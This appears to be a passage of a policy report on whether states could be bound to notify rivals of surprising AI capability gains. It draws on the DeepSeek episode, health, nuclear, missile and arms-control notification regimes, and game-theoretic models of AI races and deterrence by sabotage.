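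The first government should now change its forecast. Assume that individual models vary around the rival's typical lag with a standard deviation of 2 months, and that the rest of the government's uncertainty was about the typical lag itself. Squaring the deviations gives a total variance of 9, of which 4 comes from the variation between models and 5 from doubt about the typical lag. A standard Bayesian update then moves the forecast five-ninths of the way towards the new result:

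12 − (5/9) × (12 − 4) = 7.6 months

The standard deviation of the forecast for the next model falls to 2.5 months. If the rival releases another model 4 months behind the frontier, the error is only 1.4 standard deviations, and the government will have given such a result about an 8 per cent chance. Only the first release counts as a surprise, so a duty triggered by surprise would require one notice, even though the second model might be as dangerous as the first.

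The quiet reception of DeepSeek's V4 in April 2026, after the panic over R1, seems to fit this pattern. Updated expectations may explain the difference, depending on how far behind V4 really was. If it was 4.5 months behind, the middle of DeepSeek's own range, a government that still expected 12 months would have been wrong by 2.5 deviations and so surprised. A government that had updated to 7.6 months after R1 would have been wrong by only 1.2 deviations and so not surprised.

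If V4 was eight months behind, as the index indicates, the government that had not revised its expectations after R1 would have been wrong by only 1.3 deviations. V4 would then have surprised neither government, but only because it was further behind than R1 had been. The recorded reactions also came mainly from investors and analysts, who had more reason than most to revise their views after January 2025.

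### Changes to American assessments after DeepSeek

The Cipher Brief reported that senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said DeepSeek had surprised them, although some Pentagon employees had reportedly used its chatbot as early as autumn 2024. Chinese media had run admiring profiles of the company since 2023. Its home city, Hangzhou, offered AI developers up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year towards computing costs, which might also have drawn an analyst's attention. The article noted that these signs were easier to see with hindsight, and that secrecy makes it hard to know what the intelligence agencies had understood.

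The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which investigated DeepSeek in 2025, called for better preparation against "strategic surprise" and described the government's existing efforts as piecemeal. Among other things, it wanted the Commerce Department and other agencies to identify the companies, researchers, data centres, energy projects and smuggling networks that mattered most to China's progress. It also asked for war games involving advanced AI, contingency plans, and shared standards for testing models.

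Another of the committee's proposals comes close to a capability trigger. The committee wanted export rules to describe AI models by what they could do, such as whether they could help create weapons, as well as by the amount of computation behind them. Officials could also use such a legal definition to decide which Chinese capabilities to forecast.

The Cipher Brief focused more on the intelligence agencies. It proposed a stronger central office for technology and economic intelligence, easier contact with private companies, and regular assessments of important technologies. Officials would present these assessments to Congress and the public every year.

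The history of 1949 suggests that collecting more information might not be enough. Willard Machle, who ran scientific intelligence at the CIA, blamed the failure to predict the Soviet test on estimates of Soviet uranium that were based entirely on geological reasoning. The agency had the report from Bitterfeld but did not believe it. Its analytical office wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, and none was devoted to atomic energy. The CIA abolished the office in late 1950, and critics cited the missed test more than any other specific failure.

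The US government has since acted in some of the areas the committee identified. CAISI has tested Chinese models. Defense One reported that the 2026 threat assessment gave AI much more prominence than the previous two years' assessments, though AI's general growth could explain that even without DeepSeek. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. The committee had asked for limits on this kind of remote access.

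The committee wanted to stop exports of Nvidia's H20, a reduced-performance chip designed for China, but policy on chip sales has moved the other way. By November 2026 Chinese companies could buy the more powerful H200 with a licence, although Bessent said that they had ordered few. Anyone estimating China's future capability now has to allow for how many licences Washington will grant and how many chips Chinese companies will want.

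None of the committee's proposals would require an agency to record when it expects a Chinese laboratory to reach a particular capability, and how confident it is. The annual public assessments that The Cipher Brief suggested could include such forecasts, but publishing them would tell Beijing how much it could achieve before American officials noticed anything unusual.

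## Whose view counts in existing duties to notify

Outside AI, governments have agreed to warn each other about disease outbreaks, nuclear accidents, missile launches and troop movements. These agreements differ in who decides whether an event requires a notice, what they compare the event with and how soon the notice is due. Under most agreements, the duty to notify doesn't depend on what people expected. The public health rules are an exception, because officials consider whether an event is "unusual or unexpected".

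### Disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations bind almost every country. The older version covered only three diseases, but the current one, in force since June 2007, requires a state to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of any event in its territory that may be a public health emergency of international concern. Baker and Fidler's *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* (2006) explains that such an emergency is an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The state decides whether an event might be such an emergency, and therefore whether to notify WHO, but WHO's director-general decides whether it is one.

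Annex 2 to the Regulations contains a flow chart for this decision, WHO's *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events*. It begins with four diseases: smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, influenza caused by a new subtype, and severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). A single case of any of these automatically counts as "unusual or unexpected", so a state must report it even if its own doctors had predicted it. The UK Government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, which reflects amendments agreed in June 2024, still lists these four diseases.

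For any other event, officials answer four questions:

1. Does the event have a serious effect on public health?
2. Is it unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

A state must notify WHO if it answers yes to at least two of the questions. Otherwise, it does not notify WHO for now and reassesses the event when it learns more.

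The answer about unexpectedness changes the outcome only when exactly one of the other three answers is yes, which is the case in three of their eight possible combinations. If two or more of the others are yes, the state must give notice even if everyone expected the event. If none of them is yes, the state need not give notice, because unexpectedness alone is not enough to require it.

WHO's *Examples for the Application of the Decision Instrument* gives officials non-binding guidance on judging whether an event is serious, unusual or unexpected. To judge seriousness, they consider whether the number of cases or deaths is "large for the given place, time or population". An event may be unusual because it is out of place for the area or season, because its cause is unknown, or because patients become sicker than doctors expect. It may be unexpected because the country had eliminated the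 disease or had never reported it. Local health services must also be able to detect disease or death "above expected levels for the particular time and place", a requirement that MacDonald, Aavitsland and colleagues (2011) quote in *Detection of events of public health importance under the international health regulations*. A few hundred dengue cases in a tropical city in the rainy season may therefore not require notification, while a handful could in a city that has never had the disease.

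The baseline for an outbreak is the past record of the place where it occurs, not the worst outbreak in the world or a foreign government's forecast. A similar rule for AI would compare a laboratory's new model with its earlier ones. DeepSeek's R1 might have counted as unusual under such a rule because it was much better than V3, even though it was below the world frontier.

Each state runs a national focal point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. States must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event, according to WHO's *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)*. Because the 24 hours start only after the assessment, a slow assessment delays the notice without breaking the rule. In WHO's (2023) compilation of proposed amendments, Russia, Malaysia, India, the United States and New Zealand all wanted the article on notification to limit the assessment to 48 hours.

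*Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011* gives the whole period as 72 hours from detection, which is consistent with 48 hours for assessment and 24 for notification. By December 2011, WHO's secure website listed 24 events that the United States had reported, or about five a year. Half were associated with influenza. The others included contaminated heparin, a blood-thinning drug, and an oil spill.

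The notifying state's view is not final, because WHO may take account of reports from other sources and, under Article 10 of the Regulations, ask the state to verify them. The state must send at least an initial reply within 24 hours. If it refuses WHO's offer of help, WHO may share what it knows with other countries when the risk is serious enough. According to a WHO briefing, other states must also tell WHO within 24 hours if they receive evidence of a risk abroad, such as infected travellers or contaminated goods. They may therefore report an outbreak that the affected country's government is hiding.

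### How consistently officials apply the test

Officials can accept the same test and still apply it differently. Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues (2011), in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization*, measured how often this happens. They asked the focal points of 193 states to assess ten fictional events, and 142 replied between November 2009 and January 2010. For each event, the officials answered the four questions and said whether the Regulations required a notice. Seven experts did the same separately, and an answer counted as correct if at least five of them gave it.

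Most officials agreed when the danger was obvious. For six of the events, including a SARS-like infection that killed health workers and drinking water heavily contaminated with arsenic, between 76 and 91 per cent would have notified WHO. On the other four, the officials were almost evenly divided, with 54 to 60 per cent giving the more common answer. The typical official recognised four of the five events that the experts would have reported, but correctly left out only two of the four that the experts would not have reported. The experts could not agree about the tenth event, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease.

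One of the divided cases described the local appearance of a bacterium that no antibiotic could treat. Most officials thought this was serious, so the decision depended on whether it was also unusual or unexpected, and neither the officials nor the experts could agree on that. Haustein and colleagues remarked that growing resistance "could, somewhat cynically, be called expected", although this form was still unusual. Officials could disagree in the same way about a record AI result. Nearly everyone in the field expects models to keep improving, but they may not have expected a particular result in a particular month.

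The risk of international spread divided officials more than unexpectedness did. On 10 of 36 judgements, fewer than 60 per cent gave the most common answer, and five of those ten concerned international spread. Sixty-four per cent of officials departed at least once from the rule that two positive answers require a notice. On average, 71 per cent found at least two of the criteria satisfied, but only 66 per cent concluded that the Regulations required a notice.

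The survey probably makes states look more willing to report than they are. The officials replied anonymously about invented events, so reporting had no political or economic consequences. The researchers acknowledged that some officials may have found it more acceptable to report too much than too little. A WHO audit had found that in practice the focal points "are not yet a major source of early information". Haustein and colleagues thought the likely causes were obstacles within countries, such as weak disease surveillance or political considerations, rather than a fault in the test. WHO funded their study and employed two of its authors.

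In *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012) tested the same questions on 175 past events involving new, growing or drug-resistant infections. One investigator answered the questions using only information available at the time. Three experts then judged, with hindsight, that 46 of the events had been of international concern. The investigator would have reported 44 of those 46, but also 80 of the other 129.

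The investigator's answers matched the experts' in 96 per cent of cases on travel and trade restrictions and 81 per cent on international spread, but in only 58 per cent on unusualness, little better than a coin toss, and 50 per cent on seriousness. This is consistent with the earlier survey, in which officials disagreed most about spread, because that survey compared officials with each other, while Edelstein and colleagues compared one person's predictions with a later verdict. If a trained investigator often cannot predict whether experts will call an event unusual, an official judging an AI model in its first week would probably do no better.

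Edelstein and colleagues thought that as long as states sent so few notices, reporting too much was better than missing a dangerous outbreak. They suggested more specific criteria for "serious" and "unusual" if WHO ever needed to reduce false alarms. A false alarm about AI could harm the notifying state more, because each notice might disclose a company's secrets.

The four questions require some judgement, as Rodier and colleagues acknowledged in *Global Public Health Security* (2007), but a broad test can cover threats that nobody has thought of. A list drawn up in 2005 could not have named a disease that first appeared in 2019. Negotiators on AI would have the same difficulty if they tried to list every dangerous skill before any model had it.

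Officials seem to value the test and to want more help with it. In *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations*, Anema, Druyts and colleagues (2012) surveyed 133 focal points and found that 95 per cent considered the test always or usually useful, but half wanted numerical thresholds for particular diseases. Most thought the 24-hour deadline reasonable, although 40 per cent needed clearance from two or three people or offices before notifying WHO.

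### Nuclear accidents

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident dates from September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. It now has 136 parties, including four international organisations (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*). The duty to notify does not depend on whether anyone expected the accident. A state must give notice if an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border in a way "that could be of radiological safety significance for another State" (Centre for International Law, *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, 1986).

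The state where the accident happens judges whether it could affect other countries. It must "forthwith" notify the International Atomic Energy Agency and any country that the release may physically affect. It must then promptly send what it knows about the cause, the quantity released and the weather that will carry it. The state need not give notice of an accident whose effects will stay inside its borders, however serious, although Article 3 allows it to.

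The convention sets no radiation level above which a release becomes significant, so the parties could still disagree about whether a notice was due. But they would be arguing about doses, distances and wind, which the receiving state can measure for itself once the material arrives. If they cannot settle the dispute within a year, either side can take it to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless one of them has opted out of that procedure. An AI agreement could also make effects abroad the test. For example, it might require notice of a new capability that could break into another country's computer systems, whether or not anyone had predicted it.

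### Incidents the other side might misread

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union worried that a technical fault, an unauthorised action or "a misinterpreted incident" could start a nuclear war, so they agreed to warn each other in several situations. These duties appear in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971). Article 2 requires immediate notice of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. Article 3 requires notice if a state's missile warning systems detect unidentified objects or signs of interference, but only if these could create such a risk.

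These triggers depend partly on the notifying state's own uncertainty. American officials who saw something unknown on their warning screens might have to tell Moscow because they could not explain it. If they quickly recognised it as a meteor, Article 3 would no longer apply. They would also have to judge whether the event could lead to war, which would depend partly on how Soviet officials were likely to interpret it.

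Article 5 gives the most weight to the other side's view, but it also leaves states the most freedom not to notify. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, each state must act in a way that makes the other less likely to misinterpret its actions. It "may" inform the other side, or ask for information, when it thinks the risk of war justifies this, but it need not give notice.

The 1971 agreement required notice of a planned missile launch only if the missile would fly beyond the launching state's territory in the direction of the other state. In 1988, the two governments addressed part of the same danger with a rule that covers every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* (U.S. Department of State, 1988) requires each side to give at least 24 hours' notice, whether a test is routine or unexpected. The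 aim was still to prevent misinterpretation, but officials no longer had to consider whether a particular launch would alarm the other side.

Each notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile will come down. It is valid for four days, and the state need not send another if it postpones the launch within that time or cancels it. The agreement lets the state choose the size of the impact area and, for a launch from a submarine, name only the sea or the quarter of the ocean.

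The United States and Russia still exchange these notices, according to Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026), and similar agreements exist between Russia and China and between India and Pakistan. The US-Russian arrangement has survived some very bad periods in relations, perhaps partly because each notice reveals little and a state can decide whether one is due without knowing what the other side thinks. Ruhl's proposed duty to announce large AI training runs would have some of the same advantages.

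### When the worried state asks

Under the Vienna Document, a set of political commitments on military openness among the 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), the state that feels threatened starts the process. The third chapter, as quoted in Kyiv Post's *Ukraine calls for urgent OSCE meeting after Russia ignores Kyiv request*, covers militarily significant "unusual and unscheduled activities" of military forces outside their normal peacetime locations. A worried state can request an explanation, and the other state has 48 hours to answer. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the worried state can call for a meeting, and later for a joint session of all members.

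Under this procedure, a state does not have to guess what its neighbour expected, as it would with a trigger based on surprise, because the neighbour raises the concern itself. But the neighbour can't make the state accept its view of what is significant, and the state may deny that it has done anything unusual. In April 2021, when Russian forces had also gathered near Ukraine, Moscow replied that it was not engaged in any significant military activity that it had to report, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Triggers Risk Reduction Measure Through OSCE*.

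Ukraine used the procedure again on 11 February 2022, as its foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, announced in Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine askes Russia to provide clarifications on military activities* (2022). Defense News' *Ukraine joins Baltic nations in OSCE query of Russian troop movements* (2022) reported that a similar inquiry by the Baltic states to Belarus had already failed. According to Interfax's *Ukraine initiates joint session of OSCE Permanent Council, Security Cooperation Forum*, Kuleba wanted Russia to state the aims, exact location and end date of its activities, and to identify the units and types of equipment involved.

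The deadline passed on 13 February. Kuleba said that Russia had failed to respond, and he asked for a meeting within 48 hours to discuss the build-up of about 130,000 troops, according to The Moscow Times' *Ukraine Seeks Urgent Russia-OSCE Meeting Over Troop Buildup* (2022). Representatives of 44 states attended consultations on 16 February, but Russia did not.

Russia also missed the joint session two days later. The OSCE's *85th (Special) Joint Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2022) records Ukraine's estimate that between 126,500 and 150,000 Russian troops were close to its border or in Crimea. Canada's delegation referred to a Russian response that "made no attempt to address the legitimate concerns" of its neighbour. So Russia seems to have sent some kind of reply, perhaps a late one, which Ukraine did not accept as an answer. Russia began its full-scale invasion on 24 February.

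The request did not get Ukraine the information it wanted or prevent the war, but it showed dozens of governments that Russia would not explain itself. Moscow was claiming at the time that some units had finished their exercises and were going home, and Canada pointed to satellite images that contradicted this. Ukraine also knew what to ask about because of the images.

In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Miotto argues that states should draw on the Vienna Document to build confidence over military uses of AI. The request procedure could work for advances that are already partly public. For example, after DeepSeek previewed its reasoning model in November 2024, the United States could have asked China what the finished version was likely to do. But the models most likely to surprise a government are those it has never heard of, and it cannot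 ask about them.

### Yearly reports on unusual outbreaks

The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention also exchange information about unusual diseases, but for a different reason from WHO's. An odd outbreak might look to other countries like an accident at a secret weapons laboratory. At a conference in 1986, the parties agreed to report outbreaks that "seem to deviate from the normal pattern" in their type, development, place or timing. The reports are meant to prevent or reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions", according to *Confidence Building Measures*, a page from the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA).

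The reporting state judges what is normal, as it does under the Health Regulations. It could tell WHO about an outbreak within days, but these reports are not due until 15 April each year and cover the previous calendar year. Other governments might therefore wait more than 15 months to read about an outbreak in early January, and three and a half months for one at the end of December.

*BWC Confidence-Building Measures* (2024) lists weaknesses of the system, including low participation and doubts about whether the reports are complete and accurate. A state with something to hide can submit an incomplete report or none. Yearly reports might help governments understand a rival's general progress in AI, but they would arrive too late for anyone to repair vulnerable software before an attack.

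### Where the comparison with AI capability fails

The table sets out who judges the event in each agreement and what they compare it with.

| Agreement | Who judges | Baseline or test | When notice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Health Regulations | The state where the event occurs; WHO may ask it to verify reports | What is usual for the place, time and population, combined with seriousness, spread and restrictions | Within 24 hours of the assessment |
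| Nuclear accident convention, 1986 | The state responsible for the facility or activity | Possible radiation effects in another state | "Forthwith" |
| US–Soviet accidents agreement, 1971 | The state that has the incident or detects the object | Whether the event is unexplained and could lead to nuclear war | Immediately |
| Missile launch agreement, 1988 | The launching state, with almost nothing to judge | None: every listed launch counts | At least 24 hours before the launch |
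| Vienna Document | The worried state starts the process; the other decides how to answer | Normal locations and scheduled activities | Within 48 hours of a request |
| Biological Weapons Convention reports | The reporting state | The normal pattern of disease | By 15 April of the following year |

None of these agreements uses the receiving state's forecast as the baseline. The Vienna Document comes closest, but it requires a worried state only to express its concern openly, without revealing what it had predicted.

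The agreements also concern events or acts, not capabilities. Under the 1988 agreement, Russia must announce a missile launch, but it does not have to tell Washington that the missile is twice as accurate as American analysts believed. If Russian engineers discovered the improvement on a computer, without a launch, Russia would not have to announce anything.

A treaty can use a specific act, such as a missile test, to give the other side some evidence of capability. The 1991 START I treaty required each side to state before a missile flight test which radio frequencies the missile would use to transmit measurements and whether those measurements would be encrypted. The other side could use this information to follow the missile's performance. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a duty to announce a major test of a model and share the results. This would reveal far more than the date and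 area of a launch.

The disease rules look more promising for AI because they already use the word "unexpected", but their baseline changes slowly. Officials can compare this winter's influenza cases with those of several earlier winters. But the AI frontier rises so quickly that a strong new model will almost always exceed last year's level. Officials would need somebody's forecast, rather than past results, to tell whether the model was unusual.

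An AI gain also has no obvious starting time. The nuclear accident convention requires a state to report the time of an accident and, where appropriate, its exact location. A model may gain a skill gradually during training, and its developers may notice only when they test for it months later. A 24-hour deadline could start when training ends, when an engineer first sees the result or when a government official confirms it. The EU AI Act's two-week limit avoids part of this problem because it can start as soon as a developer knows a model will qualify.

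Other countries can often independently detect the events these agreements cover. Swedish instruments picked up fallout from Chernobyl before Moscow announced the accident, infected travellers can reveal an outbreak, and satellites photographed the Russian troops near Ukraine. A state that fails to warn its neighbours therefore risks being found out. An unreleased AI model may run in an ordinary data centre and leave no evidence that other countries can detect, so neither the receiving state nor an international body would know when to ask for an explanation.

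## Whether a state can know, and will say, that it has surprised a rival

Suppose that a Chinese laboratory's new model scores 65 on a hacking test, and that a treaty obliges China to tell the United States about any score above the American forecast. Chinese officials know the score, but the forecast is probably classified. If they think it could be anywhere from 55 to 75, with every value equally likely, they would estimate a 50 per cent chance that they have to give notice.

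If Chinese spies had read the American forecast, Beijing would know whether its gain had surprised Washington. But if Beijing gave notice for that reason, Washington might suspect a leak. A government would run more of this risk the more it knew about its rival's secret expectations. A government that preferred to stay silent could also claim it had assumed the other side already knew about the gain, and outsiders could rarely prove otherwise.

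The United States may have no single forecast for a rival to exceed. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that military planners, intelligence analysts, scientists and political leaders within one government can all judge the uncertainties differently.

### Three substitutes for a secret forecast

A treaty could replace the secret forecast with something both governments can see, most simply the public statements of the receiving state's officials. But officials rarely name a test or a date, and they also have other audiences in mind. A minister who wants to reassure voters may claim a longer lead than the intelligence agencies believe, which would entitle the country to extra notices under the treaty. One who wants money for research may claim a shorter lead, and the rival would then be excused from sending some notices.

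Published estimates of the gap between countries are more precise, and neither government has to reveal anything to use them. However, they put DeepSeek's R1 anywhere from less than two months to about eight months behind, so negotiators would have to choose one source in advance and turn its measurement of past models into a forecast of the next one. Even then, the treaty would rely on a research institute's expectations, which may differ from those of the receiving state. If officials in that state believed their rival was two years behind and the institute put the lag at five months, a model with a four-month lag could shock the officials without requiring a notice.

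The two governments could instead declare their forecasts to each other, perhaps every six months. Washington might tell Beijing that it saw a 5 per cent chance of any Chinese model scoring above 60 on a certain test by June. Only this substitute would let Chinese officials know exactly when they had surprised the American government, provided the declaration was honest.

Washington would have good reasons to declare a figure other than its real forecast. If its spies discovered a strong unreleased Chinese model and it raised the figure from 60 to 75, Beijing would start looking for the leak. Washington could avoid this by leaving the figure at 60, and might even declare 50 so that China would have to report results that American analysts expected. Beijing could do the same to Washington. Since a low forecast requires work and disclosure only from the other side, both declared figures would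 probably fall until nearly every new model required a notice.

The Vienna Document's request procedure avoids this guesswork, but a state can only ask about an advance it already suspects.

### Reasons to hide and reasons to boast

A government that knew it had surprised its rival might still prefer not to say so. The political scientist James Fearon explains why in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), a study of how rational governments can end up at war. Both sides lose something by fighting, so they should be able to find a settlement that each prefers to war. In his example, two states are dividing $100 and would each lose $20 by fighting over it.

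If both sides think their chances are even, each values a war at $50 − $20 = $30. Any division that gives each side more than $30 is then better for both. But if each is certain of victory, each values a war at $100 − $20 = $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both.

Fearon argued that rational leaders with the same information should agree about the odds of winning a war. If they disagree, at least one of them must know something the other does not, such as how well its army fights. They could resolve the disagreement by sharing what they know, but each also wants the larger share of what is in dispute. A state may therefore exaggerate its strength to win concessions or deter a challenge, or hide it if disclosure would make the state vulnerable or spoil a first strike.

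Similar motives could affect reports of AI progress. A state that has caught up may hide its progress for fear that the leader will tighten chip controls or speed up its own research. The leader may keep quiet to keep its rival from learning what is possible, or because a new hacking tool is most useful before others fix the flaws it can find. Either may overstate its progress when it wants investors, allies or a better trade deal.

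The 1904 war between Japan and Russia, as Fearon describes it, is close to an example of a rival-relative surprise. Russian leaders, like most European observers, thought their forces would almost certainly win. The Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved its army, and it had clear intelligence on Russian weaknesses. Russia made no real compromise in the 1903 negotiations because it believed that Japan would have to settle for less.

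Japan might have reached a settlement by telling the Russians how good its troops were and how it planned to win. But the Russians had no reason to believe the claim about the troops, and revealing the plan would have made it less likely to work. An AI laboratory would face the same choice over a new hacking technique, since the details that would convince a foreign government would also help it defend itself or copy the method.

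A rival may learn nothing from a bare announcement, even a true one. If a particular warning would make the rival demand less, both a strong state and a weak one would always give it, so the rival could not use it to tell them apart. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but German leaders had already discounted such talk. Three days earlier, their foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

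According to Fearon, a statement is more credible if making it requires the speaker to give up something that a weaker or less determined state would want to keep. Publishing a model's weights, as DeepSeek did with R1, can make a claim about AI more credible in this way. A confidential notice would need some equivalent, such as an offer to repeat the test in front of foreign inspectors. Fearon also allowed that states can build a reputation for honesty if similar situations recur often enough. Decades of missile launches have given Washington and Moscow chances to build one. Notices of surprising AI gains would be rare by design, so each government would have few chances to learn whether the other told the truth.

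Better information might not remove the danger. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that chance plays a large part in whether a particular war begins. Fearon also described a second cause of war, the commitment problem, in which both sides know the facts but one cannot trust the other to keep a bargain. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both causes to advanced AI and considers the commitment problem more serious. If that is right, an honest notice could make war more likely, because a state might learn from it that its rival will soon be too strong to hold to any agreement.

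### What happens when competitors learn where they stand

Economists and political scientists have studied a different danger, that competitors will neglect safety in order to finish first. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, asked whether this danger grows when the competitors know more about each other. Their model has the following rules:

1. Each team has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and µ.
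2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest value of c − s builds the AI first. It succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
4. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if another team succeeds. The number e measures enmity between the teams.

If e is 1, a team considers a competitor's success as bad as a disaster. A large µ means skill matters more than cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team can do better by changing only its own. They did this for teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's.

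If two teams with µ = 2 and e = 1 know nothing, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. A team that reduces its safety slightly from 1 gains as much from the better chance of winning as it loses from the added risk of disaster. Neither team has a reason to reduce its safety, so the risk of disaster is zero.

If each team knows only its own capability, c, it chooses a safety level of c/2. Weak teams take more risks because they are unlikely to win otherwise. The risk of disaster, averaged over the capabilities the two teams might have, is one-third.

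If capabilities are public, the weaker team will give up all its precautions, because losing is as bad for it as a disaster. The stronger team can then win only if its safety level is no higher than its lead, so with a lead of 0.3, its safety level can be at most 0.3. The average risk rises to five-twelfths.

The result depends on the numbers, as a second case shows. Here skill matters less and the teams are less hostile:

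| What each team knows | Risk if µ = 2 and e = 1 | Risk if µ = 0.5 and e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest whether teams are more or less hostile to each other, but public information is more dangerous than private information only when they are more hostile. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested that less hostile teams could sometimes share more, and that more hostile teams should keep their knowledge to themselves.

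The size of the gap matters more than these averages show. In the first case, a team with a capability of 1.5 that knows nothing about its competitor chooses a safety level of 0.75, which leaves a 25 per cent risk if it wins. If it learns that the competitor is at 1.2, its lead is only 0.3 and the risk rises to 70 per cent. If it learns that the competitor is at 0.4, it can choose complete safety and still win, so the risk falls to zero.

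In this model the team with the higher score always wins, which leaves out the luck involved in research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, kept most of the rules for a race between two states but gave the weaker one some chance. Let the lead be the difference between the two states' values of c − s. Their formula can be written as:

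leader's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

The number m measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.3, the leader has a 57 per cent chance of winning if m is 1 and a 95 per cent chance if m is 10. At higher values of m, states usually have more to gain by cutting corners, and the race becomes more dangerous.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that private information is never safer than no information. Whether private or public information is more dangerous depends on m. In their main example, with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public information is more dangerous once m passes about 6, where a lead of 0.3 gives an 86 per cent chance of winning. At lower values, private information is more dangerous, because luck matters so much that two closely matched states gain little by cutting corners, and public information also lets a state that is far behind see that racing is pointless.

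It is unclear which side of that line AI is on. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be high when a technology improves on an existing one and low in early research, though they acknowledge that it is hard to measure. Most new AI models refine earlier ones, which suggests a high m, but a laboratory looking for a new method may depend more on luck.

Their historical examples give the theory only modest support. They contrast South Africa's secret nuclear weapons programme, which did not start a race with its neighbours, with Sputnik, which revealed a small Soviet lead and prompted the United States to speed up its own satellite. They attribute the American reaction partly to Eisenhower's underestimate of Soviet progress, but US intelligence had forecast a satellite launch for 1957. Pressure from Congress and the press may explain the reaction better than new information does.

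Neither model includes a notification duty, but both suggest that the choice of baseline would matter. If states had to give notice only of capability gains that surprised their rivals, a notice from the state behind would always mean that the gap was smaller than the leader had thought. In a decisive race, this news makes a leader cut corners. The leader would never be notified that its rival was further behind than expected, although that news could reduce the risk to zero in the example above. Months without a notice could reassure the leader somewhat, but only if it trusted its rival to comply.

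Under a frontier baseline, the leader would send most notices, and the state behind would learn from them that the gap had widened. In both models, that should make the race safer. But this may not hold between bitter enemies. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in another model, a wider gap was more dangerous when enmity was high. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a trailing state that is only moderately hostile or not very capable does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

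The models leave out much of what a notification duty is for. Public information is always true in them, and Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the states in their model cannot choose to disclose what they know or spy on each other. A state that learns of a rival's advance can change only its own safety level and cannot repair vulnerable software. Enmity is also fixed, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest that countries could reduce it by building trust and warn that secrecy can hinder this.

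### Gains that look like a threat

In the race models, a state also can't attack its rival's project. That possibility is central to an argument Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made in 2025, which they called mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a critique, summarises the argument as follows. The first state to control superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain, would probably dominate the others. The major powers know this and watch each other. A state that saw its rival making significant progress would sabotage the project, and the expectation of sabotage would deter both sides from trying to be first.

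This argument depends on what the watching state believes. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes the likely targets as projects "perceived as imminent threats". A laboratory could be years away from superintelligence and still provoke an attack if foreign analysts thought it was weeks away. A rival that discovered an unannounced gain could be especially alarmed, because its officials would have to raise their estimate of the laboratory and would also wonder what else it had concealed.

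AI Frontiers describes two ways the watching state could be wrong. American officials might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was only preparing a national cloud computing service. Or they might miss a powerful new model design and fail to respond at all. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, a key assumption is that states can monitor for a certain level of AI progress and stop it in time.

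These mistakes could do more harm as AI projects become harder to disrupt. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that deterrence could eventually depend on the threat of missile strikes alone, which it calls dangerously unstable. AI Frontiers describes a situation in which each side expects the other to attack once it believes superintelligence is close. Each then has a reason to strike first, even if neither is sure how far the other has got.

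Notices might correct the first kind of mistake, since Beijing could tell Washington what its chips were for. But a duty triggered by surprising gains would not require Beijing to do so, because China would have made no such gain. Washington would also have little reason to believe the explanation, since a government with a secret superintelligence project would say the same thing. Fearon's reasoning about announcements applies to reassurances as much as to threats.

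A duty to notify would require a state that had made a dangerous gain to identify its own project as a target. AI Frontiers expects such a state instead to spread false information that understates its progress. If Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right that rivals would sabotage such a project, states would be least likely to report the gains that their rivals most wanted to know about.

The mild American response to R1 offers little help in judging the argument, because R1 was not a bid for dominance.

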